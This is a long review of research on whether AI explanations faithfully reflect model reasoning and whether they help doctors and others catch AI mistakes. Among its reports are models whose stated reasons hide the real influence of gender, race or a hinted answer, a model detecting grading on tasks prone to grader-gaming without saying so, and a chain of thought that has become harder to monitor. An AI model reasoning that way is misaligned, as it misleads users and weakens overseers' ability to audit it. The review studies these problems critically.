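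Some answers may have matched the user's opinion by coincidence, leaving nothing to disclose. To limit this, the researchers counted only cases where the same model took no firm side without the clue. Another language model judged the reasoning. A second judge found more stated intentions for every model, so the exact rates are uncertain, but its results supported the main findings. The experiment tested opinions rather than diagnoses, but a hospital's model might also get much of its information by searching records, where it could find a colleague's earlier guess.

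*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can leave out the hint and still be faithful. A model might weigh the woman's symptoms just as it describes, yet give a different diagnosis than it would have without the professor's opinion. Its stated reasoning would then be true but incomplete, like a counterfactual that mentions only an applicant's debt ratio. The hint test can't distinguish this from reasoning that the model made up to fit the hinted answer. In both cases, the radiologist wouldn't learn that the professor's opinion changed the diagnosis.

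### Predicting the next answer

The hint test also stops working if models stop following the hints. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that this is happening as models improve, and they quote Anthropic's admission that it had no viable dedicated test of reasoning faithfulness for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They propose that a faithful explanation should help someone predict the model's other answers, a standard like the one Selbæk and Hammer applied to SHAP and LIME. For example, if a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, a reader should expect a different answer for a much younger patient.

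They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven data sets, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Except in the moral dilemmas, the two cases in a pair differed in at most two features. For each pair, a second language model, called the predictor, saw the first model's answer to one case and guessed its answer to the other, both with and without reading the explanation. The team used five predictors and calculated how much of the possible improvement the explanations delivered:

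normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

For GPT-5.2, explanations raised the predictors' accuracy from 72.5% to 82.1%. That is 9.6 points out of a possible 27.5, a normalised gain of about 35%. All 18 models had a positive gain, from 11% for the smallest to 37%. In a separate comparison using only Qwen 3 models, the explanations shown to users helped the predictors more than the chain of thought did, perhaps because the chain of thought was more than five times as long.

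Part of the gain may come from correcting the predictors' own bias. Without an explanation, they predicted too often that the answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, and explanations roughly halved this rate in most cases. The two strongest predictors gained only about five points of accuracy, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

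An explanation could also help simply because it is sensible, whether or not it describes the model that wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different company's model that had given the same answer:

| Model family | Normalised gain with the model's own explanation | Normalised gain with another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
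| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation was more useful than another model's, which the researchers take as evidence that models have some access to their own decision criteria. But the other model's explanation provided 88% to 95% of the same benefit, so most of the measured gain isn't evidence that a model can report on itself. The explanations may still be accurate, because models that give the same answer may weigh the evidence in similar ways.

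### Explanations that misled every predictor

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. About 7% of explanations from leading models were highly misleading, ranging from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 8.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The two smallest models had higher rates, 12.9% and 15.1%. The definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation, so some of these cases may have been hard to predict anyway.

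In one moral dilemma, a self-driving car can continue into a concrete barrier, killing the four men in the car, or swerve, killing four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude explained that both options would kill four people and that the car should not take active measures to cause harm. GPT-5.2 also argued against deliberately steering into pedestrians. When the researchers swapped the genders, so that the women were in the car and the men were crossing, both models chose to swerve. Both models spared the women each time, although neither explanation had given gender as a reason.

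In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000 a year in 1994, and cited her occupation as the main reason. When the researchers changed her race to black and her marital status to divorced, the model predicted that she earned less. Its original explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, we can't tell whether race, marital status or both affected the prediction.

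A single reversal can also be luck, because models vary from run to run, but in a check on two open-weight models, this randomness explained less than half of the gap between the actual score and a perfect one. Hidden prejudices were not usually the problem either. In the income data, changing someone's sex, race or age did not make a highly misleading explanation more likely, but changing their education or occupation did. Explanations were least useful for moral dilemmas (an average normalised gain of 6%) and most useful for diabetes (43%). For one mid-sized model, explanations of moral dilemmas made the predictors substantially worse.

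### Do medical models use the findings they cite?

In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) applied a test of this kind to six models, using 150 clinical questions based on the US medical licensing exam. The models were GPT-4o-mini, GLM-4.7-Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and two medical models, MedGemma-27B and OpenBioLLM-8B. Each model gave an answer, its reasoning and a short list of the clinical concepts behind the answer. The researchers then removed each concept from the question, one at a time, and asked again. If the answer changed, they counted that concept as causal.

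One question described a newborn girl with a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini diagnosed DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder, and predicted low parathyroid hormone, citing five concepts. Removing the heart defect from the question changed its answer, but removing the jaw and palate details did not, nor did removing the mother's substance use. Three of the five concepts counted as causal, for a score of 0.6.

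Across all models and questions, only 23.3% of cited concepts were causal. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%). It was also lower when a model answered more consistently over ten repeated runs (rank correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency is a sign of faithful reasoning, and suggest that models may learn shortcuts that work well in exams and then add plausible medical language.

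Random variation in a model's answers is a simpler explanation for part of this pattern. A model whose answers vary at random will often change its answer when someone removes a concept, even if that concept had no effect. OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in about 73% of repeated runs, so asking the same question again would produce a different answer at least 27% of the time. Its causal share was 28%, which chance alone could produce if its answers varied as much in the removal test. MedGemma gave its most common answer in 96% of runs, so chance explains much less of its 23%. Bolla and colleagues describe no control for this, such as asking the unchanged question again. If wrong answers are also less stable than right ones, random variation would make the wrong answers look more faithful.

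In the newborn case, GPT-4o-mini changed its diagnosis after one of three rewordings that kept the clinical content the same. Two of the concepts counted as causal, DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism, were the model's own conclusions. The published summary doesn't list them among the baby's findings, so it is unclear what text the researchers removed.

Redundant clues cause the opposite error. If a patient has five classic signs of a disease, removing any one may leave the diagnosis unchanged even though the model used all five. Easy questions probably contain more redundant clues, which would make correct answers look less faithful. The researchers acknowledge that such clues can distort the score.

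The study also warns against treating agreement between models as confirmation. MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time but shared only about 9% of their cited concepts. That low overlap is less surprising given that a single model's lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts from one run to the next. The lists may be unstable, or they may name the same finding in different words. A doctor would still be unwise to assume that a cited symptom decided the answer, but the study doesn't show that correct answers have worse reasons behind them.

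### Tracing the computation

Changing the input shows what a model responds to, but not the steps between the input and the answer. Researchers have started to trace those steps inside the network. They identify patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable features and follow how one pattern triggers another. They can then suppress a pattern to see whether the output changes.

Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes what happened inside a Claude model as it added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens, although it had not computed the sum that way. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations people had written,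 but developed its own method of adding during training.

In the same work, researchers looked inside the model when a user had suggested a wrong answer to a hard mathematics problem. They could sometimes see the model working backwards from that answer, choosing intermediate steps that would lead to it, even though the written steps ran forwards like an ordinary solution. This supports the suspicion that a chain of thought can be a justification even when it comes before the answer.

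Later tracing has found things that models leave out altogether. According to Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency that analysed Anthropic's system card for its June 2026 models, internal tools found signs in about 24% of training episodes on some coding tasks that the model had detected it was being graded. The model almost never wrote this down. The figure applies to tasks with a high risk of the model gaming the grader, and it fell to about 3% in real use.

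Tracing also has limits. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method captured only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that a person needed hours to understand the result. People can also misinterpret the internal patterns, as with the loosely fitting labels in XNNTab. Tracing therefore gives stronger evidence that a particular explanation is false than that one is complete. Developers still have reason to pursue tracing. In the GPT-6 Astra model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, OpenAI reports that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. OpenAI also says auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

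### What are stated reasons good for?

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) takes the most sceptical position. It concerns language models that explain people's decisions, but its argument also applies to models' accounts of themselves. Wang distinguishes predicting a decision, giving a plausible rationale for it and explaining it. A system could do the first two by guessing well and then adding a persuasive story. Wang says that before crediting a system with an explanation, researchers must show that guessing and storytelling alone could not have done as well. Mayne and colleagues came close to such a test when they swapped explanations. A model's own account beat an outsider's by 1.7 to 4.3 points of normalised gain, which is evidence of some self-knowledge, but not much.

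Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to also ask whether stated reasons help people make better decisions. A medical model, for example, could give the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the choice to the doctor. They treat such reasons as arguments for a person to evaluate, rather than as reports of what the model did. They still value faithfulness, since they hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But they doubt that altering the input is a good way to measure faithfulness, because a language model may change its answer over a missing comma, or ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training.

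Their two claims are compatible only if the reader can check the argument without relying on the model. A doctor can look up whether the woman smoked and judge whether smoking and a shadow justify a scan, so the advice can be sound even if the model reached it in some other way. The doctor still needs to be careful, because readers often find such text persuasive even when the answer is wrong. A rejected loan applicant, however, wants to know why the lender's system turned her down, and a good argument for turning her down doesn't tell her that.

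Mayne and colleagues conclude that stated reasons are imperfect but too informative to discard. They recommend using them alongside other methods, and warn that reasons that are good on average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. An auditor could therefore treat a stated reason as a hypothesis to test. In the income example, the auditor could submit the executive's profile many times unchanged, many times with only her race changed, and many times with only her marital status changed, then compare how often the prediction reverses in each case.

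## Do explanations help people notice when an AI is wrong?

A radiologist usually gets one answer and one explanation from a model and has to decide whether to follow its advice, whereas an auditor can run the model hundreds of times to test a stated reason. The explanation helps the radiologist if it leads her to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls appropriate reliance. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting correct advice is underreliance.

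Neither trust nor agreement with the AI shows whether she succeeds. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, define trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. Both can rise while she catches fewer mistakes. Suppose a program is right about 80 of 100 X-rays, and the only question is whether each film shows a tumour, so that rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. These invented numbers show what might happen:

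| | Follows right advice (of 80) | Follows wrong advice (of 20) | Agrees with the program | Decides correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 64 | 10 | 74 | 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 76 | 18 | 94 | 78 |
| Explanation that exposes mistakes | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |
| Follows all advice without looking | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |

The persuasive explanation raises the radiologist's accuracy by four points, so it would look like a success in a study that measured only accuracy. But she now follows 18 of the program's 20 mistakes instead of 10, and she would be even more accurate if she accepted every answer from the program without looking at the films. If the program were right only half the time and she followed its right and wrong advice at the same rates as before, the persuasive explanation would lower her accuracy from 65% to about 53%. The explanation that exposes mistakes helps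 her far more, though it barely changes how often she agrees with the program.

### Seeing inside the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. Across four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

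Participants who saw the two-item formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than other participants did on ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped because the model was more accurate than they were. The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

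The formula was a completely faithful explanation, because it was the model. The researchers suspected that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them too much to look at. In the last experiment, they told some participants which apartments were unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. A hospital could copy this only if it could identify unusual cases before the radiologist saw them.

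Experts can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted people's incomes. Six used charts from a GAM, and five used SHAP. The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average, which made the predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed. Only one noticed that "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." were the same category under different names.

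Few of the 197 data scientists surveyed by the same team could accurately describe what the charts showed. Many were inclined to deploy the model even when shown nonsensical explanations, although more experienced people were less so. These studies had no group without the tools, so they couldn't show whether the tools had made things worse. *Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) made that comparison with 119 practitioners. Those with the tools spent a fifth as much time on the task and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model.

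### Explanations alongside a recommendation

Many early studies reported that explanations improved people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it more would improve their decisions. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

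Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from a law school admission test. About 100 people completed each version of each task. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and its stated confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words that had most influenced the AI were also highlighted, people were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either, even when a person had written them.

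Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to raise people's accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and the law questions, so the effects nearly cancelled out. But on the book reviews, people with explanations did about 5% better when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to people, who may have learned to rely on it less.

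Later research is mostly consistent with this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. It also cites a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) which found that AI advice improved performance but that explanations added no further improvement. Some explanations could still help and others do harm, with the effects cancelling out in the average.

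In their own experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations improved people's accuracy, but only by making them follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. The persuasive explanation in the table has the same effect, which raises accuracy whenever the AI is right often enough.

Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two assessments, one from the car's photographs and one from its specifications. People followed the AI more when the assessments agreed, although the researchers had arranged for it to be just as accurate when the assessments disagreed. Disagreement didn't change people's decisions. Ignoring it was reasonable here, but people might also ignore disagreement when it means the AI is more likely to be wrong.

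### Arguments written by language models

Language models can write an argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed 125 people questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had studied science at school but mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves. Each participant saw eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and judged whether each answer was correct.

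| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the chain of thought | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, but their figures support this only weakly. Both raised acceptance of right answers by about 14 points, while one-sided arguments raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points and chains of thought didn't raise it. People shown arguments for and against accepted wrong answers least often. But each group had only 25 people, so each figure for wrong answers comes from about 100 judgments, and a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

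A second language model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first had answered, so the arguments couldn't be a record of how the first model reached its answer. Yet in 83% of cases, participants said the arguments helped them understand how it had done so, compared with 56.5% for the first model's own chain of thought.

Language models can also sway people on questions they can judge for themselves. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of answers to common-sense questions, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). GPT-4o wrote arguments for and against each answer. An argument for a wrong answer raised its rating by almost half a point, but an argument for a right answer lowered its rating, by 0.26 points on questions about social situations and 0.44 on general knowledge. Palta and colleagues suspect that people began to doubt an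 obvious answer when they saw someone defend it.

As a result, people found it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. They still rated right answers higher on average, but the gap shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 on the social questions and from 1.9 to 1.1 on general knowledge. Showing arguments on both sides also narrowed the gap compared with showing none, to about 1.0 point on the social questions and 1.5 on general knowledge. Two-sided arguments may therefore help people who can't judge an answer, like those in Palod's study, but confuse people who can.

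Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, had a language model write deliberately persuasive explanations for wrong answers. They asked 205 people to rate their trust in 40 answers on a seven-point scale and to say what they had based each rating on. When people based their ratings on the explanation (about 65% of the time), they rated wrong answers 4.53 on average and right answers 4.59. When they used their own knowledge, they rated wrong answers 4.47 and right answers 5.76. Nobody rated answers without explanations, so the study can't show how much trust the explanations created. It also measured only stated trust, and people might have decided differently if they had needed to act on the answers.

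In both of these studies, researchers ordered the arguments. A model that explains its own answer may be less persuasive, or more.

### Why do explanations persuade?

One of several proposed reasons is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence, much as they might trust a doctor who talks fluently about a disease. In November 2026, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues applied this idea to chains of thought in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a system seem to be thinking. Lack and colleagues argue that people defer to the system when they also believe it knows more than they do. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since people wouldn't let just anyone who can think calculate a drug dose.

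They cite research in which explanations with random content still seemed to raise trust, and they want developers to stop asking models to give users reasons. But their argument is mainly theoretical, and they say that a chain of thought does not necessarily increase deference. In Palod's experiment, a chain of thought didn't make people accept more wrong answers.

The explanation itself can also hide the mistake. *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) reports that models defending a wrong answer often reframed the question or mentioned only the details that supported that answer. A reader has to go back to the original question to notice either, and that takes effort.

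A second reason explanations persuade people is that they save effort. People who see a tidy chart may feel they have understood enough and stop looking, which would explain why the practitioners in Kaur's study finished much faster with the tools. The 2024 study attributes its results to bounded rationality, the idea that people with limited time and attention settle for a conclusion that seems good enough.

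A third possibility is that people accept explanations that confirm what they already think. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that this makes language models especially convincing, because the models tend to agree with their users. A radiologist who already suspects cancer may stop looking for other causes when an explanation mentions the patient's smoking. There is less evidence for this than for the role of effort. One of Palta's results points the other way, since people lowered their ratings of answers they already thought likely after reading an argument for them.

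### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

If people overrely on an AI because checking its advice is hard work, explanations should help when they make checking easier. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 731 people across five studies. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that sometimes made mistakes.

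Explanations made people less likely to follow wrong advice in hard mazes but made no difference in easy ones. People also followed wrong advice less often when the explanation was easier to understand, and when they could earn more for a correct answer. This suggests that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it.

If a maze takes two minutes to solve and the AI's explanation takes 90 seconds to check, checking saves little time, so people may accept the answer without looking at the explanation. Checking is much more worthwhile if the maze takes ten minutes to solve and the explanation still takes 90 seconds to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people had to estimate the calories in a photographed meal. The explanation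 listed the ingredients, but to check it, people had to estimate the calories in each ingredient and add them up.

An explanation that works this way doesn't have to be faithful to how the AI reached its answer. For example, people can see whether a path drawn through a maze reaches the exit or hits a wall, even if they don't know how the AI found it.

Many high-stakes decisions offer no such check. Nobody can confirm today that a loan applicant will default next year. An explanation might expose an error in her file, but if all her details are correct, it can't show whether the prediction is right. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, whom Palod and colleagues cite on this problem, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that explanations rarely enable "complementary performance", in which a person and an AI advisor together do better than either would alone.

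Pointing people to evidence may work better than giving them an account of the AI's reasoning. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations more in their decisions said they relied on the AI more, and those who used the underlying evidence more said they relied on the AI less. These are only correlations, and they may arise because people who already distrust an AI are more likely to look at the evidence.

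### Making people answer first

Designers can also make it harder for people to accept an AI's advice without thinking. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested such designs, called cognitive forcing functions, in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Users might have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, or wait for the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these designs reduced overreliance, but that people also followed correct advice less often. Participants performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chose software by user satisfaction would probably reject the most effective designs.

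A forcing design can make people reject good advice, which can cancel the gain from catching more mistakes. Suppose the design leads the radiologist with the persuasive explanation to follow 12 pieces of wrong advice instead of 18, and 68 pieces of right advice instead of 76. She catches eight of the program's mistakes instead of two, but her correct decisions fall from 78 to 76. The design could still be worthwhile if the mistakes she catches are missed tumours and the good advice she rejects would only have spared some patients a second scan.

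Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tried something similar in their third experiment. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they heard about the model, then priced them again with its help. Those who saw the formula corrected the model's large mistakes better than similar participants in the first two experiments had. The researchers think that people who had already studied an apartment were more likely to have noticed its odd layout. But they also changed other parts of the procedure, so they can't be sure that answering first made the difference. Pricing everything twice also took extra work, which would be a serious burden for a radiologist with a hundred films to read.

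## What do explanations do for doctors using medical AI?

Doctors know their subject and can examine the patient, so they might use explanations better than the volunteers who priced apartments and solved mazes. When the AI reads scans, the explanation is usually a heat map. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI that reads medical images. In 37 of them, the explanation scored parts of the image by importance, and the most common method was Grad-CAM.

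### What a heat map over a scan can show

An image network shrinks a picture as it processes it. By the last stage, it has reduced the film to a coarse grid, and hundreds of feature detectors have each given every cell a number for how strongly they respond there. Grad-CAM combines these numbers:

heat(cell) = max(0, Σ w(k) × A(k, cell))

A(k, cell) is the response of detector k in that cell, and w(k) is how much the tumour score would rise if detector k responded slightly more strongly, averaged over the grid. Cells with a negative total are set to zero. Software then stretches the grid to the size of the film and colours it.

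The result can be very coarse. If the grid has seven cells on each side and the film covers 35 centimetres, each cell is five centimetres wide. A tumour one centimetre wide would take up about a twenty-fifth of a cell's area.

Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues note in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025) that even a sharp map shows which part of an image influenced a model's output, but not which feature in that area mattered. Suppose a program reports a collapsed lung and the map highlights the right side of the chest. The network may have responded to the collapse or to the tube a doctor had already inserted to treat it. The radiologist has to guess which, and will probably think of the collapse first.

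### Heat maps against radiologists' markings

Researchers test heat maps by comparing them with areas that radiologists have outlined. The hit rate, which *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) uses, is the percentage of outlined areas that contain the map's brightest point. A stricter score divides the area where the map and the outline overlap by the total area they cover. If a radiologist outlines 10 square centimetres and the map highlights those 10 and another 20, the score is 10/30, or 33%, even if the brightest point is inside the outline.

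Early results for saliency maps were poor. According to *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, Arun and colleagues (2021) applied eight saliency methods to networks that looked for pneumonia and collapsed lungs, and concluded that using such maps in medical imaging needed additional scrutiny. Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven methods with a human benchmark on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM did best, but all seven differed significantly from the benchmark. *MedicalPatchNet* points out that Saporta's overlap score covered only X-rays where the network had correctly found the disease, so it left out the mistakes that a doctor most needs to catch.

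Newer networks haven't solved the problem. In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) reported hit rates for 520 findings on films from Stanford Hospital:

| Who or what chose the point | Point fell inside the outlined area |
|---|---|
| Radiologists, marking the most representative point | 88.8% |
| Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121, an older type of network | 57.5% |
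| Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, a newer type called a transformer | 38.1% |

On films from two hospitals in Vietnam, the rates fell to 32.7% for the older network and 22.4% for the transformer. Results also depended on the disease. At the US hospital that supplied the training films, Grad-CAM on the older network located enlarged hearts 96.4% of the time. But an enlarged heart is a large target that is always in about the same place, so a map that pointed to the middle of every chest would do well too.

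Three-dimensional scans are even harder. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist checked 150 Grad-CAM maps from a standard 3D network. Only 37 highlighted the right slice of the scan, and none pointed to the core of the lesion.

Some doctors respond to such maps by distrusting the model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), a study of a muscle disease, radiologists complained of "very broad and generic" highlights. Five of the seven fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

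These tests measure whether a map is plausible to a radiologist, not whether it is faithful to what the network used. If the network used something other than the disease, a faithful map will count as a miss.

### Shortcuts in the COVID-19 models

During the first year of the pandemic, researchers reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 accurately on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, showed that such systems relied on shortcuts and failed at new hospitals. A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data for some reason other than the disease. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* gives the patient's position and text printed on the film as examples.

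The way developers collected their data made shortcuts almost inevitable. They often took X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. A network could then separate the two groups by any consistent difference between the sources, such as lettering style or image contrast, and could learn that difference more easily than the faint signs of infection.

DeGrave and colleagues found the shortcuts using explanation methods, generative networks that can produce altered versions of a film, and tests on outside data. This is good evidence that explanations can help researchers who are looking for faults and can examine many films, but weaker evidence that they help a doctor who sees one map for one patient.

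Even researchers can ignore what a heat map shows. *Checklist for responsible deep learning modeling of medical images* (2020) reviewed published COVID-19 studies with radiologists and found that some included heat maps even though the maps highlighted the wrong parts of the image. In others, the colours covered the lungs so thickly that nobody could see the disease underneath. The checklist therefore recommends that researchers print the plain film beside the map and have radiologists check the map.

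DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a model on data from elsewhere does not rule out shortcuts, since the same shortcut may work there too. For example, if two hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed, a network that recognises X-rays taken in bed will seem to recognise severe disease at both.

Since then, researchers have developed ways to look for shortcuts more directly:

- *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one kind of difference, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can tell the COVID-19 films in a data set from the others, that shortcut exists. The researchers found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a data set that computer scientists had assembled, but none in three that medical professionals had curated.
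- *Mask of truth* (2024) covers up parts of chest X-rays and eye images. A network that still gives the right diagnosis when the relevant part is hidden must be using something else. A radiology resident also tried to classify the masked X-rays, to check whether a person could still do it.

Developers can run the first kind of test before training a model, but it finds only shortcuts that somebody thought to look for.

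### Can heat maps warn doctors about a biased model?

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised trial published in the medical journal JAMA. They recruited hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states, and 457 completed at least one case. Each case described a hospital patient with acute respiratory failure and included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. Participants judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. They assessed each separately because a patient can have more than one.

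The cases came in this order:

1. Two without AI, to measure the participants' own accuracy.
2. Six with AI predictions, three from a reasonably accurate standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. By random assignment, 226 participants also saw heat maps and 231 did not.
3. One with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high chance of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common in old age.

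On their own, participants were right in 73.0% of assessments. The AI changed this as follows:

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

If researchers repeated a trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true effect. None of the four intervals includes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain any of these changes. But the estimated benefit of adding heat maps to the biased model was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2, which does include zero.

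Heat maps may therefore have helped somewhat against the biased model, or made things slightly worse. But even a benefit of 7.2 points would have left more than a third of the damage. With the standard model, heat maps seemed to add 1.5 points, but the two intervals overlap so much that this could be luck.

The researchers had expected the maps to expose the model's errors, but in the trial they did little to expose them. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the maps were meant to be obvious, since the model was focusing entirely on areas unrelated to the patient's condition. Such an explanation would count as revealing in *Fool Me Once? (2024)*, a study of explanations of chest X-ray advice, because both the advice and the explanation are wrong and the faulty explanation can expose the faulty advice.

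One likely reason is that participants had to do most of the reasoning about the map themselves. To be suspicious of a glow over the bones, a doctor has to assume that the map is accurate, remember that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, and realise that the model may be using it to guess the patient's age. The ribs also overlap the lungs on a chest X-ray, so a blurred patch over bone can look like a patch over lung. A doctor who sees only that the model used the chest area may be reassured.

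The diagnosis may also have seemed reasonable, since an 80-year-old with respiratory failure could well have pneumonia. Most of the lost accuracy came from a fall in specificity, the share of people without a disease whom doctors correctly clear of it. So the biased models led participants to diagnose diseases their patients didn't have.

Participants answered an online survey rather than treating real patients, and they were younger than average, with a median age of 34. Radiologists might have understood the maps better. Doctors who used one program for months might also notice that it diagnosed every old patient with pneumonia, which is hard to spot in three cases.

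### Ten sonographers and their different reactions

Nicolson and colleagues tested an explanation with more content than a heat map. Their model uses an ultrasound image of the baby's head to estimate how far along a pregnancy is. It is a prototype network like those Rudin proposes, so it can show which parts of earlier images the new one resembles. Nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor made the same estimate for 65 images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with its explanation as well.

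The model's estimates reduced the participants' average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it further to 14.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone was off by 9.4 days, so the participants would have done better on average by copying it. They weren't experts at this task, because sonographers normally measure the baby's head and look the result up on a growth chart.

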